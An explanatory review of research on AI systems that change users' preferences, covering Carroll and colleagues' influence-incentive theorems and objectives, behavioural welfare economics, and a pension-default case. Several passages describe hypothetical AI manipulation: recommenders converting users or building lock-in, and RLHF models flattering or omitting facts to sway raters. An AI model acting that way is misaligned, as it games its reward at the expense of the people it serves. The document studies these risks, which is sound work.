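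The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate plans. If an objective rewards an AI only for acting randomly, and random actions happen to change someone's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive even though the system has no representation of those preferences. An influence incentive also doesn't have to be bad. For example, a good maths tutor may well make a student like maths more.

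The definition is strict because it requires every optimal policy to influence the person. If two policies are both optimal and only one changes her, there is no influence incentive under this definition, yet training could still produce the policy that does.

### Long and short horizons

In Bob's case, influence seems to become more attractive as the AI looks further ahead, and Carroll and colleagues prove a related theorem. It covers any finite, deterministic situation in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after the AI has moved her to the second. If changing her would let the AI earn a long-run average reward per step that exceeds the best it could earn without changing her by some fixed margin, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

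The proof relies on changing the user reducing the AI's reward only once, while the benefit keeps growing. Converting Bob earns the AI 110 fewer points than doing nothing at the first step and 90 more at each later step, so conversion gives a higher total when 90 × (H − 1) exceeds 110, where H is the horizon. The theorem doesn't quite cover his case because he returns to his original view when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is the same.

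The theorem is about optimal policies and doesn't show that training would find them. Williams and Carroll's experiments with simulated users suggest that training sometimes can.

Shortening an AI's horizon reduces its incentive to change the user for later reward, but it can also lead the AI to recommend clickbait. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline earns more immediate reward than ordinary news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system therefore shows clickbait if it looks only one step ahead and news if it looks further. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

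A longer horizon could create other problems, such as an incentive to build up an addiction that increases the system's reward only after many sessions. It is unclear whether recommender systems have learned to do this.

Influencing the user can also be optimal only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing her loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. A one-step horizon is too short to change her. With a horizon of 2 to 5 steps, influence is possible, but leaving her alone earns more. Influence is optimal from 6 to 15 steps, and leaving her alone is better again from 16 onwards.

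Developers may not know how far ahead their system effectively plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation separately, but scored it by how long the user kept watching in that session. Each time developers retrain such a system, it learns which videos lead to long sessions, given the recommendations that follow. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining can bring it to the same policy as a system that plans whole sessions, if its predictions are accurate. Real recommenders only partly meet that condition, because they make errors and their users and videos keep changing.

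### Eight objectives

If no horizon is safe, another approach is to change which reward function scores each step. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the score that reward function θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's reward function is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end. Each sum runs over all the steps, and the AI maximises the sum's expected value.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | Why it seems reasonable | What resembles it |
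|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase clicks |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | RLHF, if each word is a step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | If later views don't count, the AI should have no reason to change them | Learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards |
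| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θ at step t if the AI does nothing) × r(θ, t) | People should be free to change their minds without the AI | Some proposals for recommenders |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that preserve the natural evolution of θ | The constraint rules out influence | A new proposal |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Most recommenders in 2024, and RLHF if each reply is a step |
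| Privileged | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | One view may be the right one | Methods that correct for people's biases |
| ParetoUD | Any policy that meets the two conditions below | No version of the person should be worse off than without the AI | A new proposal |

ParetoUD combines what Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability with Pareto efficiency. A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as if the AI did nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Among these policies, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy does better by one set of preferences without doing worse by another.

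Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to change the user than real-time reward does, because the user's earlier objections don't count. The AI benefits from converting Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. Bob becomes a believer and scores the conversion at 100, whereas if the AI had done nothing, he would have scored that at 10. In RLHF, a model could similarly earn a high rating by using flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient facts to win over the rater before she finishes reading.

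Optimizing Bob's initial reward function protects him if the AI meets him before he becomes a believer. If the AI meets him afterwards, it keeps him a believer and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function later may not help, because by then he may just ask for more of the same. They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, then keeps encouraging those ways of thinking.

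Initial reward, which scores an AI by the user's original preferences, can also lead it to change those preferences. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant that maximises his original goal makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, but is worried and thinks he is falling short of his new goal.

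In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. If he became one, he would come to hate the life. An AI that follows his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him at it, although by then he scores every step at −10.

Natural-shift reward avoids some lock-in because its standard changes as the person would have changed without the AI. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI still makes him a poet. It also doesn't reward the AI for improving on how his preferences would have developed.

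Privileged reward depends on choosing the right θ. One candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but no one can put a real person in that state and ask her what she wants. Even a well-chosen θ can lead the AI to move the person away from it, as happened to Derek.

The table below shows what the other seven objectives recommend in three of the examples. Bob starts with his original view, and the horizon is long enough for the later effects to count.

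| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
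| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until he is disillusioned, then news |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

In two of these entries, the AI exploits the last step. Under real-time reward, it ends with clickbait because the loss of trust comes too late to lower its score. If it planned at least two steps ahead at every step, it would keep showing news. Under final reward, the AI stops encouraging Derek just in time for him to want to be a poet again at the final evaluation.

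Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three examples, in each case by leading the AI to inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. ParetoUD can permit influence when a person's possible reward functions agree enough. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, and would come to prefer whichever career an AI encouraged. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

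But caution can also prevent influence that many people would want. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it does, she exercises, feels energised and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to influence only Diana. An objective based only on scores and transitions can't distinguish between them. A designer could add details that do, such as whether the AI misled anyone, but would have to know in advance which details matter.

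These are toy examples with invented numbers. They prove that each objective can fail or become too cautious, but they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

### How closely existing methods fit

RLHF resembles a final-reward objective if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges all the words after reading the last one. If each reply counts as a step, ordinary RLHF looks myopic, because it optimises one reply at a time.

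The comparisons also rest on strong assumptions. The system must be able to tell what state a person is in, different people's preferences must change according to the same rules, and training must cover enough of the possible situations. Where these assumptions fail, the learned reward function mixes many people's views from different moments. Carroll and colleagues think optimising this mixture is like arbitrarily choosing a privileged reward function, and could still lead to harmful influence.

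The people who rate a model's replies usually aren't its users. Training on paid raters' judgements directly rewards the model for influencing the raters, and the model influences users only if the same behaviour works on both. Raters also may not be reporting their own preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that raters judge whether a reply meets the standards for a good reply of its kind. If so, the risk is that the model learns to sway how raters apply those standards.

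The theory fits better when users rate their own conversations. Training a system to maximise the total of a user's ratings for every reply in a conversation resembles real-time reward, while using one rating at the end resembles final reward. The theory is therefore more relevant to companies that train on their users' thumbs up and thumbs down than to those that rely on paid raters.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

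The dynamic-reward model can represent some kinds of preference formation well. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* in which players come to like whatever task they do. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much a player likes putting onions in pots rather than delivering plates. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate halves it. A player who starts at 0 reaches 0.5 after one onion and 0.875 after three.

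Every dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions can earn more reward. A robot that maximises real-time reward might therefore block the plates until she starts working with the onions. One that maximises initial reward might stop her from picking up an onion, in case she came to enjoy it. In both cases the robot shapes her preferences by controlling what she can do, without saying anything to her.

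But the player always has a complete reward function, even before she has tried either task. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would output if applied to her in her current state, so everyone in the model has a complete one. Such a method would score deep treads for the first-time boot buyer even if she has never ranked treads.

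A reward function that scored every option equally would describe the buyer as indifferent rather than undecided. Every policy would then tie with doing nothing according to her current preferences, so under ParetoUD only the preferences she might later form would constrain the AI.

Preference reversals cause a further problem because the model allows only one reward function for each cognitive state. A student may choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Learning from his choices and learning from his prices would then give him different reward functions at the same moment. Training raters to use a particular rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, can also change what the method outputs.

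A modeller could treat each question as an action that moves the person into a new cognitive state. This fits the evidence that questions shape preferences, and Kanwal and Tran argue for much the same view, calling elicitation "an intervention in preference formation". But then an assistant can't use questions to find out what someone would have preferred if nobody had asked.

Carroll and colleagues present Taylor's career choice as a success for ParetoUD, since the AI helps someone who would otherwise stay stuck. But encouraging Taylor to cook and encouraging Taylor to teach both satisfy ParetoUD, so the AI has to choose between them arbitrarily. Taylor would then sincerely prefer whichever career the AI chose. Real-time reward and initial reward don't favor one career over the other either.

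Taylor might also want to make the decision without being pushed. The model can represent this preference only indirectly, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and their results, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a future version could score those changes directly. This would help someone with a view about how she wants to form her preferences, though she might construct that view too.

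### The missing neutral baseline

The inaction policy raises a separate problem, because the preferences a person forms as she chooses may have no natural course for the AI to leave undisturbed. A shop, for example, has to list its boots in some order. Suppose 40% of first-time buyers come to want a deep tread if the list is alphabetical, and 60% do if it is sorted by price, cheapest first. If 60% also want one after talking to an assistant, the assistant has influenced buyers compared with the alphabetical list, but the share who want a deep tread is the same as with the list sorted by price.

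The choice of baseline would matter much less for experienced walkers, who would probably want the same tread after seeing either list. The definition of influence is therefore least reliable for people with unsettled preferences, whom an assistant can influence most easily.

Researchers who study social media face the same difficulty. They have compared recommendation algorithms with a feed that shows the newest posts first, with other algorithms, with random recommendations and with no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define but still consider the concept useful for theoretical analysis. Where nobody can define inaction well, they advise extra caution about influence.

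Kanwal and Tran propose that the baseline should depend on the setting. They suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor, because a good tutor also changes what students want. They add that inaction is a poor baseline when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone would preserve the harm. This seems right, but it gives whoever chooses the baseline a lot of power. For example, a company could make its assistant look harmless by comparing it with a pushy salesperson.

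Researchers could partly address this problem by measuring influence against several reasonable baselines and reporting all the results. If buyers who used an assistant ended up with preferences far from those they would have formed under any of the shop's usual lists, that would be strong evidence that the assistant had influenced them. If the result depended on which list served as the baseline, the researchers should say so.

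### Replies and later work

Kanwal and Tran build on the dynamic-reward model by tracking people's beliefs separately from their preferences and separating what the AI does from the interaction structure, which is how its action is presented. The AI's action and the interaction structure both affect the person's next beliefs and preferences. In a shop, the action would be recommending a boot, and the interaction structure would be the page layout and the wording of the questions, which designers control. Researchers could vary the two independently to see which one changed people's preferences.

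The separation works less well for chatbots, where the system chooses the content and the wording together. Their model also assigns the user a preference state at every step, including the first. They don't specify what that state consists of, so a later version of the model could allow it to include options the user has not ranked, but they don't develop such a version.

Kanwal and Tran also criticise ParetoUD for making alignment trivial. They argue that inaction always satisfies it because inaction leaves the person's reward function unchanged, so an AI following it would often do nothing. The worry about excess caution is justified, and Carroll and colleagues share it. But the argument isn't quite correct, because people's preferences can change while an AI does nothing. Inaction passes the first condition because it is as good as itself, but it can fail the second, as it does for Taylor.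 Kanwal and Tran would instead allow influence within limits on how a person's preferences develop.

Other recent work tries to track changing preferences but not what changed them. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a record of a user's preferences and revises it when, for example, she gets a new favourite drink. The paper defines the best action by her true preferences at that moment. This avoids holding her to an old preference, but it would treat a preference the agent had created the same as one she had formed herself.

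Models already struggle to keep up with users' changing preferences. *HorizonBench* tested 25 frontier models on long conversation histories in which a life event had changed what a simulated user wanted, although the user never stated the new preference. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain, and adding memory or retrieval tools didn't recover the lost accuracy. To the user, this would look like lock-in, but it happens because the models fail to notice the change, and a different training objective wouldn't by itself correct that.

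Tests of this kind can also miss influence altogether. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) scripts preference changes in advance for most of its simulated users, specifying the old value, the new value and the session after which the change takes effect. About 10% of the users have no scripted changes and serve as a control group. The design can show whether an assistant notices a change, but because the changes are scripted, it can't show whether the assistant would have caused one. Testing that would require simulated users whose preferences respond to what the assistant says, and a comparison group that goes through the same sessions with a different assistant or none.

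## Deciding what is better for someone without settled preferences

A new employee asks an AI assistant to fill in her paperwork, including a form for the company pension. The assistant has to preselect either "enrol" or "do not enrol", and she will probably keep whichever it selects. If she has no settled preference about saving, her acceptance won't show that the assistant picked the better option, because she would have accepted the other one too.

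Economists worked on this problem before AI researchers did. Welfare economists judge whether people are better or worse off, usually by their own choices. Behavioural welfare economists try to do the same when those choices depend on how the options are presented. Some economists rely on the choices that stay the same however the options are presented, while others think opportunities matter more than preferences. AI researchers have proposed combining a person's partial judgments into one utility function, or limiting how far an AI system may change what the person wants.

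### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame. C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the set of situations that count as evidence about her welfare. Option x is unambiguously better than option y, written x P* y, under this condition:

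x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

The condition covers long menus as well as pairs. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, whatever it is, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best for her, since she chose it from the full range, or the jam may be best, since she chose it when the decision was easy. Neither is unambiguously better, so the criterion allows both.

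P* has no cycles. If a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, she could never choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would have a better alternative on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel rule this out by assuming that G includes every finite menu and that she always chooses something. An assistant that only swaps an option for an unambiguously better one will therefore never lead her back to where she started.

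If she chooses an option from a menu in any situation in G, the criterion also never ranks anything else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that P* leaves unranked. They also show that when frames have only small effects, the results are close to those of ordinary revealed preference.

When frames have large effects, the criterion leaves many pairs of options unranked. In the keyboard experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students' average offers ranged from about $16 to $56, depending on the last two digits of their social security numbers. If one student's maximum price varied over that range, the keyboard would be unambiguously better than the money at prices below $16, and the money would be unambiguously better at prices above $56. The two would be unranked at prices in between. Adding another anchor could widen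 this unranked range but never narrow it, because adding situations to G can only remove rankings.

The more frames a researcher tests, the more likely even a rare exception is to turn up. Suppose someone picks one option over another in 95% of all possible frames. If a researcher tests ten frames at random, there is a 60% chance that the person picks that option every time. With fifty frames, the chance is 8%. An AI assistant can word a question in endless ways, so if every wording counted, few options would be unambiguously better than another unless they were better in nearly every respect. Bernheim and Rangel warn that using every conceivable situation might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

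Their remedy is to remove situations in which the person misunderstood her options. They imagine someone who chooses x when both options are described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing and the room is too dark to read it. The choice of x is the better guide. Another example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left before stepping into the road, although she knows the traffic comes from the right. Evidence about attention, memory or knowledge can identify such cases. But an employee may understand both pension options perfectly and still accept whichever one the assistant preselects. Both choices then stay in G, so the criterion can't rank the options.

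Asking a person which of her conflicting choices to trust settles the conflict only if the analyst has already decided that her answer outranks those choices. Bernheim and Rangel treat the answer as one more choice, which, like any other, may depend on how the question is framed. Going with what she chooses under most frames doesn't work either, because there is no neutral way to count frames. An assistant that tried ten wordings that mention retirement and one that mentions this month's rent could easily produce a majority for saving.

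Another problem is that respecting every choice in G means respecting manipulated choices too. If a chatbot persuades a reader to choose a sponsored book, and the conversation counts as a valid situation, she is no worse off by this standard. Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude situations that manipulate people, but their formula doesn't define manipulation.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call the unrefined criterion "rather unhelpful". Its defenders reply that it still sets upper and lower limits on how much a policy helps someone. This defence is reasonable for prices, where the limits may be close enough together to decide the question. For an assistant, the criterion is probably most useful for ruling out options a person would never choose, even when it can't pick among the rest.

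### Consistent choosers

An employer usually sees each employee choose under only one default. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) show how to learn something about preferences from these choices.

Suppose a company assigns defaults at random. When option A is the default, 70% of people take A, and when B is the default, 40% take A.

| Group | Share | Evidence |
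|---|---|---|
| Always take A | 40% | This many take A even when B is the default |
| Always take B | 30% | This many take B even when A is the default |
| Follow the default | 30% | Everyone else |

The people who would choose the same option under either default are the consistent choosers. They make up 70% of the total, and 40 out of those 70, or 57%, prefer A. The general formula is:

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = a ÷ (a + b)

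The variable a is the share of people who choose A when B is the default, and b is the share who choose B when A is the default. Nobody needs to know which individuals would choose the same option under either default.

The calculation needs four assumptions. Which default people face must be unrelated to what they would choose. The default must not change how much they want to end up with each option. People who would choose the same option under either default must prefer that option. And making an option the default must not lead anyone to reject it.

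If some people do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, they are wrongly counted as consistent in the table. Suppose 10% of people do this. Then only 30% always take A and 20% always take B, so 60% of the consistent choosers prefer A. Counting the contrarians adds equally to both groups, which pulls the estimate towards half. Since the original estimate of 57% is above half, the true share is at least 57%.

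The assumption about consistent choosers can also fail. Someone who always puts off saving may refuse a pension under both defaults and regret it later, but the method would count her refusal as her preference. It would also not detect the influence of any frame that both groups shared. If everyone read the same leaflet promoting early retirement, some consistent choosers may have constructed their preference while reading it.

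Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American company that changed its pension default in April 1998. When employees had to opt in, 49.1% enrolled, and when they had to opt out, 85.9% did. So 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. It is harder to determine what the other 36.8% wanted, because their choices depended on the default.

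| Assumption | Default-followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults may repel some people | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| Defaults only attract | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also: followers want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Also: people follow the default when they have little to gain by changing it | 56.1% | 69.2% |

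The estimates differ because default-followers may not want the same things as everyone else. In this company, consistent employees were more likely to prefer enrolment if they belonged to a demographic group with a higher share of consistent employees. This suggests that default-followers were less keen on the pension, although a comparison between groups can't prove this about individuals.

Goldin and Reck suggest learning about default-followers by changing how easily people can decide, without changing what they want. In the example with A and B, a simpler form might reduce the default-followers from 30% to 10% of people. If 45% then always took A and 45% always took B, the slim majority for A among consistent choosers would disappear. Of the 20% who began to choose for themselves, a quarter would have taken A and three-quarters B.

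Simplifying a form to learn what people prefer works well if the simpler form lets them express a preference they already had. But if someone had no view on pensions until the form made her think about them, the form helped create the preference it was meant to measure. The preferences of people who began choosing consistently after the change might then depend on how the form was simplified. A company could check by trying two equally simple forms that present the same facts in different orders.

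Goldin and Reck acknowledge that if default-followers have no preferences that matter, the analysis should end with the consistent choosers. The followers' welfare would still matter, but their default would have to be chosen on some other basis, such as their income in retirement. The calculation also describes a group, while an assistant usually serves one person. If the assistant knows nothing about her, the 57% figure is a reason to guess that she prefers A, but she may well belong to one of the other groups.

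### Opportunity instead of preference

Both approaches so far stay close to what people choose. Many behavioural economists go further and try to work out what someone would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and think it misrepresents how people's minds work.

Infante and colleagues' main example is the defence of nudges by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent is supposed to have consistent preferences, but nobody explains where they come from.

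Infante and colleagues ask the reader to imagine Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact. They see no reason to assume that SuperReasoner would choose the cake equally often wherever it was. He knows exactly how much sugar it contains, but he can't work out from that how much pleasure should count against health. If he hadn't already decided how to weigh the two, better reasoning alone may not be enough to decide it.

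An experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen raises the same difficulty. They asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they decided in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Being hungry today is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one was the mistake.

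Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistaken, such as paying more for the same electricity because the tariff is confusing. In that case there is an objective ranking, from the lowest bill to the highest, but they deny that a similar ranking exists for apples and Mars bars.

Sugden therefore proposes to judge institutions by the opportunities they give people. He develops this idea in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, using a contractarian approach. He addresses his recommendations to citizens, who might all agree to a set of rules because each of them benefits, rather than to a planner who decides what is good for them. In a later reply to critics, he maintains that this approach puts opportunity before welfare and before particular ingredients of welfare, such as health. A person who wants salad on Monday and cake on Tuesday benefits from being able to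 get either one when she wants it, and nobody has to find her true preference.

Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking account of everything she considers relevant. On this view, a preference is a kind of judgment, so inattention or excessive optimism can distort it, as with any other judgment. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which defines rationality by how a person's attitudes fit together rather than by how she reasons. A purified preference would then be one that fits with her other attitudes, and purification would not require imagining a perfect reasoner inside her head.

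This answers the psychological objection better than the practical one. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. A student could make her attitudes consistent by adopting either price. If both prices fit equally well with everything else she thinks, purification can't determine which one she should adopt.

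*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces such disputes to a conflict between the principle that people's own choices should determine what is good for them and the principle that what is good for them shouldn't depend on context. When choices depend on context, no theory can fully respect both principles.

Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives Sugden's criticism, so economists have less reason to adopt Sugden's more radical proposal. The argument seems right about the framework's unrefined criterion, which uses only choices and needs no hidden preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's method of removing suspect choices is closer to preference purification, but it relies on evidence that someone misunderstood her options rather than on a theory of what she would ideally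 want.

The opportunity criterion often doesn't help a planner who must still decide what to put at the front of the counter. One set of opportunities is clearly larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more. But two defaults with the same options usually give people the same formal opportunities, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either. Sugden could reply that he never meant to advise a planner, and that the default hardly matters if people can easily change it. That is a good reply for lunch but a weaker one for a pension, because an employee who changes her mind at fifty can't go back and make thirty years of contributions.

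### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases. Armstrong has also proposed a way to use people's inconsistent judgments without choosing one as the truth. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he observes that people have very few preferences in mind at any moment but can produce many more when prompted. An employee filling in a form may not be thinking about her old age, but if asked, she could probably say whether she would rather be poor at seventy or have less to spend now.

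Armstrong starts with the judgments a person makes within their mental model of some part of the world. The person compares two sets of possible situations and judges, more or less strongly, that one is better. Each judgment is a partial preference because it covers only what the person is thinking about.

A one-step hypothetical is a short intervention, such as a friend's question or an item on television, that would lead her to make such a judgment. Armstrong wants an AI to estimate which model and which judgment each possible intervention would bring to mind over a period such as a week. For each estimate, the AI assumes she has faced no other intervention in that period. This keeps earlier questions from influencing later answers and limits the AI's power to change her while it learns about her. Nobody could ask a person all these questions, so the AI has to predict most of her reactions.

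His 2019 research agenda is to combine partial preferences into a single utility function. The result then depends heavily on how the AI combines them. Suppose it predicts an employee's reactions to twelve hypotheticals about enrolling in a pension. Her reactions to the ten about retirement each favour enrolling by 3 points, and her reactions to the two about this month's rent each favour not enrolling by 4. If the AI adds up all the points, enrolling wins by 30 to 8, but if it first averages the points for each topic, not enrolling wins by 4 to 3. The AI could ask her which method to use, but the wording of that question may affect her answer.

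A commenter asked Armstrong whether such hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make up answers that they later defend. He replied "a bit of both". He expects the answers to conflict, especially on new topics, but not to be random, so they still contain information. He also points out that people won't defend answers to questions that nobody asks them.

Predicting a person's answers instead of asking her questions deals with the risk of changing her, but it leaves open what those answers show about what is better for her. If a question about old age would make her want to save and a question about rent would make her want to spend, an AI that predicts both reactions perfectly knows how she would construct a preference in each case. To act for her, it still needs a reason to give one question more weight than the other.

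### Limits on changing what someone wants

Kanwal and Tran limit how an AI may affect a person's preferences over time. The AI tries to increase its estimate of her well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and getting what she wants, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints.

Their constraint on influence compares the assistant's policy with a baseline, such as doing nothing. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at step t, between her average preference state under the assistant's policy and her average preference state under the baseline. A preference state here is a set of numbers describing what she wants, from momentary urges to lasting values. The constraint is:

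Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is the total influence allowed, and δ is the most allowed at any one step. A change of 0.1 that lasts for twenty steps uses 2 units of the total, while a change of 0.5 that fades after three steps uses only 1.5. Lasting influence therefore uses more of the total, which seems sensible. In the formula, δ limits how far she can be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a speed limit. An assistant could therefore move her to that limit in a single step.

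Because the formula uses averages, it can miss influence. Suppose an employee would have stayed neutral about saving, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an assistant tosses a coin and persuades her either to love saving or to hate it. Her average state is still 0, so the formula measures no influence. Comparing the full range of outcomes under the two policies would reveal the influence.

The constraint on later endorsement is simpler to write:

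D(τ, θ) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that has happened, and θ is the person's preference state at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she is at that point with what happened, compared with some readily available alternative, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

An assistant can satisfy this constraint by changing the person who will do the judging. The constraint on influence is supposed to prevent that, but a small influence may be enough to change someone without a settled preference. Much of the change may even happen without the assistant, since people tend to like an option more after choosing it. An employee enrolled in a savings plan by default might be glad of it in ten years, but she might have been equally glad of the extra spending money if the default had been different.

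Researchers can test for this by assigning defaults at random and later asking both groups whether they approve of the outcome. If 85% approve under either default, their approval is no reason to prefer one default to the other. If 85% approve of being enrolled and only 50% approve of staying out, that is better evidence for enrolment, though people may still have reasons to rationalise one outcome more than the other.

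The remaining constraints cover coherence, beliefs and empowerment:

- Coherence limits the conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values.
- Her factual errors should not be expected to grow, at least where they affect what she wants.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

The belief constraint is the easiest to defend, because it concerns facts. Coherence is riskier on its own. If someone wants to save but keeps spending, an assistant could remove the conflict by persuading her to stop caring about old age. Empowerment resembles Sugden's concern with opportunity, except that Kanwal and Tran also want to protect a person's ability to form new beliefs and preferences.

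They deliberately leave the tolerances, the baseline and the measures of distance open, and describe them as choices that involve values as well as facts. A company that earns more when users spend more has a reason to make B large. Users could set their own limits, but most would probably accept whatever limit the company preselected, so the original problem would recur when they chose their settings. A public body could set outer limits for everyone and let users choose stricter ones. It would still have to decide how much influence is too much, but it would have less to gain than the company from a permissive limit.

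Kanwal and Tran also suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. This makes sense for an assistant that handles someone's money for years. But the constraints only rule out some policies, and choosing among the rest still requires an estimate of what is good for the person.

### Choosing the pension default

All five approaches can be tried out on the company that Goldin and Reck studied. It enrolled people at 3% of their salary by default and added 50 cents for every dollar they contributed, on contributions of up to 6% of salary. An employee earning $40,000 would by default pay in $1,200 a year and receive another $600. She could keep the employer's share only if she stayed for two years.

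If someone would accept either default, enrolled or not enrolled, the unambiguous choice criterion can't determine whether the assistant should enrol her. The criterion could still help with the details. Once she understands the fees, she will presumably never choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds, so the assistant shouldn't preselect it.

Nearly four in five of the consistent choosers wanted to enrol, which is a reason to preselect enrolment. But Goldin and Reck also found that employees who were likely to leave within two years were disproportionately against enrolling. The assistant should therefore ask her how long she expects to stay. She may be much clearer about that than about how much she wants to save, and how long she stays affects whether she would keep the employer's money.

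An assistant concerned with opportunity would make the decision easy to reverse and remind her that she can change it. That concern doesn't completely favour either default, because she may not be able to get at her savings when she needs them if she enrols, and she gives up $600 for every year she waits.

Armstrong's method would let the assistant consider how she would feel about rent, emergencies and old age without raising each of them. The answer would depend on the weights, as in the example with twelve hypotheticals. If several reasonable sets of weights all favoured enrolment, the assistant could be fairly confident. If they gave different answers, it should not treat the result from any one set as her preference.

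Kanwal and Tran's constraints would forbid the assistant from misleading her about the employer's contribution, and would allow it to tell her about the contribution if she didn't know. The limit on influence is harder to apply, because leaving the form blank isn't a neutral baseline at an opt-in company, where it means she doesn't enrol.

For an employee who expects to stay and can afford her contributions, enrolment in the retirement plan with an easy way to opt out looks like the better default. If she has no settled preference, the reasons for enrolling her are the employer's contributions, her likely income in retirement and what similar employees chose. The assistant should give her those reasons, because she can check them and disagree. It should not say it chose enrolment because she wants it.

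## Assistants that help people form preferences

An assistant that gives the new employee reasons to join the pension is already helping her form a preference about saving. Researchers have begun to build assistants to help people form preferences, and have tested them mostly on shopping and writing. They built on assistants that ask questions.

### What an interview can find out

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. They call this method generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants did one of three tasks: choosing news articles they would like to read, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or judging which email addresses are valid.

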